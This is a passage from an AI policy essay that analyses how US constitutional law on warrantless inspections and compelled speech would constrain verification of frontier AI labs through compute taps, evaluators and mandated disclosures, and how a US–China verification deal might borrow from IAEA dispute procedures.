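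The exception has since become harder to use. Los Angeles required hotels to keep a register of guests and show it to any police officer on demand, and owners who refused could be arrested on the spot. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the U.S. Supreme Court struck down the inspection rule by five votes to four, because a business must have a chance to take its objections to a neutral decision-maker before it faces a penalty. The majority said the Court had treated only four industries as closely regulated: liquor, firearms, mining and car junkyards. Hotels did not qualify because running one is not dangerous in itself, even though guests can misuse a room. Rory Little writes in *An “opportunity for precompliance review” is constitutionally required*, a SCOTUSblog analysis, that the decision appears to restrict the exception more generally.

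A cloud company looks more like a hotel than a mine, because it rents chips to customers who mostly use them for harmless work, and it may not know what they are doing. A frontier laboratory is a better candidate for the exception, since its own leaders say that its product could cause a catastrophe. But a court would still have to add a fifth industry to an exception that the majority in *Patel* described as narrow. New York's highest court rejected the exception under the state constitution in *People v. Scott* (1992), so the office that New York's RAISE Act creates might need warrants even if federal courts allow inspections without them.

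The hotel case left in place the duty to keep a register, so a legislature could probably require cloud companies to record who rents large clusters. Officials could then demand the records with an administrative subpoena, a simple form that an agency can issue itself without evidence of a violation. The company could object before paying any penalty, and if an official reasonably feared tampering, the police could guard the records until the hearing.

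Using hashes to detect tampering with evidence would be less expensive than posting a guard, even if the hearing took months. Verification therefore reduces the harm that judicial delay does to evidence, but it does not stop a dangerous training run from continuing in the meantime.

### A device that never leaves

A network tap stays in place after an inspector would have left, which raises a problem that the courts did not have to settle in these three cases. In *United States v. Jones* (2012), the Supreme Court held that police conducted a search by attaching a GPS tracker to a suspect's car and following its movements for four weeks. A tap on a company's cables would probably count as a search too.

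The best argument for allowing verification without a warrant comes from the justices' reasons for requiring warrants. In *Barlow's* they objected to giving officers in the field nearly unlimited discretion over when and whom to search. In *Patel* they feared that the police would use inspections as a pretext for harassment. A device that hashes the same kind of traffic at every large data centre leaves officials no choice of target and reveals almost nothing until an audit. It would meet the third condition in *Burger* better than the police search of Burger's junkyard did, since the record did not show why officers had picked his yard that day.

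The argument gets weaker as the device collects more. An owner can see from a warrant what the inspector may look for, but a tap that stored customers' conversations in readable form for years would have hardly any limits. A careful statute would specify what the tap may record, require a judge to renew its authority periodically, and let the company challenge each demand for the underlying traffic. This would give courts more work in the early years than they have now.

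Consent would avoid much of this litigation. A legislature could obtain it by making taps a condition of a licence to run a large cluster. But the majority in *Patel* did not think an ordinary business licence was enough to expose a hotel to inspections, and companies could also challenge the condition itself.

Under the same cases, a laboratory's employees may report what they see, and the government may use it without a warrant, because an owner cannot reasonably expect to keep secrets from his own staff. The majority in *Barlow's*, however, refused to treat a government inspector like an employee. METR's staff entered Anthropic by invitation, but the evaluators that AB 1 would assign might count as agents of the state, and a company that did not want them could ask a judge what they were allowed to search. Whistleblowers do not raise this problem, which is another reason to protect them.

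### Making a developer publish what its models can do

A tap collects information whether or not the company says anything, while a disclosure law makes the company speak. The First Amendment limits when the government can compel speech. American courts apply tests of different strictness, so the outcome often depends on which test they choose.

The most lenient standard comes from *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985). Philip Zauderer, an Ohio lawyer, advertised that clients would owe no legal fees if they lost, but did not mention that they might still have to pay court costs. The Supreme Court held that Ohio could require him to disclose that possibility. A state may make a business disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial information" about its services if the requirement is reasonably related to preventing deception and not unduly burdensome.

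California lost under a stricter test in *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024). A state law required large social media companies to report twice a year to the attorney general on how they defined and moderated categories such as hate speech and disinformation, and the attorney general had to publish the reports. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, held that this part of the law was probably unconstitutional. Because the reports made companies express opinions on contested political subjects rather than simply describe the terms of a sale, the court applied strict scrutiny. Few laws survive this test, which requires a compelling interest and a law narrowly tailored to it.

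Elon Musk's company xAI is challenging California's AB 2013 in court. The law requires developers to publish a summary of the data they used to train any generative AI system offered to the public in the state. The summary must cover 12 topics, including the datasets' sources, their size and whether they contain copyrighted material. xAI sued on 29 December 2025 and called the law a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime", as quoted in Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). It argues that the law compels speech, is too vague, and takes its trade secrets without compensation. The last claim has some basis, because the Supreme Court held in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) that trade secrets can be property the government may not take without compensation.

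*Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (2026), from the newsletter Popular AI, reports that a federal judge, Jesus Bernal, refused in March to suspend the law. He treated the summaries as probably commercial speech and applied intermediate scrutiny, which requires the law to directly advance a substantial interest. The Ninth Circuit heard xAI's appeal on 18 November, and one of the judges, Danielle Forrest, asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information would end. The court had not ruled by 28 November, and the duty remains in force. According to *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* (2026), a page by CAIDP, which advocates for the law, Anthropic and OpenAI are already working to comply.

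California's defence of AB 2013 would be hard to extend to secret models. The attorney general argued that the summaries help consumers choose between products and are therefore "classic commercial speech" (MLex, *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court*, 2026). But consumers can't buy a model that never leaves the company. The Knight First Amendment Institute, which supports the state, argues more broadly in its *xAI v. Bonta* brief (2026) that such laws inform people as citizens as well as consumers. That argument could apply to an internal model, but it departs from the commercial reasoning that led to a lenient test for AB 2013.

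Investors may be a better audience to cite. On 9 November 2026, the Ninth Circuit ruled on two California climate laws from 2023, in a suit by the US Chamber of Commerce and other business groups (Morrison Foerster, *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place*, 2026). Under the ruling, the state may require large companies to report greenhouse gas emissions from their own operations and the energy they buy, because investors have a use for accurate figures. It probably may not require them to report emissions by their suppliers and customers, which the companies can often only estimate, or to publish assessments of climate-related financial risk, which involve predictions and value judgements on a politically disputed subject. The court applied strict scrutiny to both blocked requirements.

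By analogy, some of the proposed AI disclosures look much safer than others:

| What a developer would have to publish | Closest part of the climate ruling | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Total compute used in training | The company's own emissions | Fairly good chance of surviving |
| Scores of internal models on specified tests | The company's own emissions | Uncertain: the scores are facts, but the choice of tests may be disputed |
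| What its cloud customers trained | Emissions by suppliers and customers | Poor, unless the company already holds accurate records |
| Forecasts of its next model's abilities | Climate-risk assessments | Poor |
| A safety case | Climate-risk assessments | Poor if the state dictates which risks matter and how to discuss them |

The comparison is only suggestive, because the ruling decided whether to suspend the laws during the lawsuit, not whether they are valid. A lower court must still decide whether the emissions law can stand without the blocked part. California could also argue that preventing deadly catastrophes is a more compelling concern than climate reporting. Still, the pattern is a problem for Kokotajlo's plan because outside scientists need the safety case to judge what a score means, and the safety case is the easiest part to challenge in court. A score alone has the best chance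 of surviving. Anthropic's discussion of automated research in its securities filing would at least help a state argue that investors care about internal capabilities.

Good verification might weaken the case for compulsory publication. In rejecting the duty to report other companies' emissions, the judges pointed out that the state could produce its own estimates. If California had taps that measured training compute, a developer could argue that the state did not need to make it disclose anything. The state could then publish the total itself, subject to claims about trade secrets. No equivalent device measures capabilities, so the state would need its own evaluators with access to the model, which again raises the question of entry.

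### When the other party is a state

None of these constitutional cases would help an American inspector in Shanghai. The International Court of Justice can hear a dispute only if both governments accept its authority, and neither the United States nor China is likely to let foreign judges rule on its most important technology. Verification between them would need a substitute for ordinary courts, and critics of AI 2040 doubt that the plan provides one.

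One critic argues that all of the plan's instruments ultimately depend on human judgement. Somebody has to decide whether missing compute is an accounting error or part of a covert project, and whether a safety case is sound. In several of the disasters that Kokotajlo's team imagines, the monitoring works but people explain away the warning. Regulators defer to the companies, or leaders underestimate a risk because they want to succeed. The threat to destroy its data centres may deter a government from deliberately breaking the deal, but it cannot make officials interpret ambiguous evidence honestly. The critic proposes that decision-makers commit in advance to standards such as telling the truth even when it harms them. This seems a weak remedy, because the people most likely to explain away a warning would also judge whether they had kept their word.

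The other criticism is that the plan has no procedure for reaching decisions. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* gives an example from the scenario, in which a Chinese company gets promising results in 2031 with models that keep learning after release. Chinese regulators think the work is safe and American ones want to ban it, so the dispute goes up to the two presidents, who bargain and threaten each other until they agree on a ban. The post objects that agreements normally exist to limit this sort of bargaining, and cites the World Trade Organization's system for settling disputes as an example. Governments would hesitate to expose their economies to destruction without knowing what steps would come first. A procedure acceptable to one side might also be unacceptable to the other. Two parties can't settle a disagreement by majority vote, and neither would want to give a third country the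 deciding vote.

One of the plan's creators replied that the team had debated how much structure to include and thought it had chosen well. The creator argued that openness and mutual vulnerability would improve on the present even if governments had to improvise a way through each dispute, and said the team would welcome a better procedure. This is a fair answer to someone who prefers no deal, but it doesn't address the critic's point that a vague deal may never be signed. The critic added that nuclear deterrence benefits from a clear signal, because radar shows when missiles are in the air, whereas with AI the signal would be the opinion of experts who often disagree. The World Trade Organization is also a less encouraging example than the post suggests, because its appeals body stopped hearing cases in December 2019 after the United States blocked new appointments.

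Nuclear inspection offers a closer model, because different bodies establish the facts, judge whether there was a breach, and decide on the punishment. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) report what they found. The 35 governments on the agency's Board of Governors vote on whether a state has broken its obligations. If they find a breach, the Board reports the state to the UN Security Council, which can impose sanctions. Because the inspectors never decide on a punishment, states can accept their presence more easily.

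Iran's case shows how long this can take. In 2003 inspectors found traces of highly enriched uranium at Iranian sites. The measurements were sound, but Iran said the particles had come in on imported equipment. The agency compared them with centrifuge parts from Pakistan and in 2005 concluded that the results tended to support Iran's explanation for most of the contamination. Iran had also failed to report other nuclear work, and the Board found it in non-compliance that September. The Security Council imposed its first sanctions in December 2006, more than three years after the inspectors' first reports. A large covert AI project could pass California's threshold in days. Having a procedure also doesn't guarantee that states will wait for it. In June 2025, Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites the day after the Board again found Iran in breach.

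A deal between the United States and China could copy the first two stages. Technicians from both countries would report that a hash had failed or that 20,000 chips were missing, and a panel with members from several countries would decide whether the explanation was credible. The panel would have to decide within days to keep up with a training run, and the cluster might have to pause in the meantime. The third stage could not be copied, because either country could veto Security Council sanctions against itself. They would have to agree beforehand how each would respond to an adverse finding, such as by withholding new chips or shutting down an equal amount of compute, and then carry out that response even if the other government still denied the breach.
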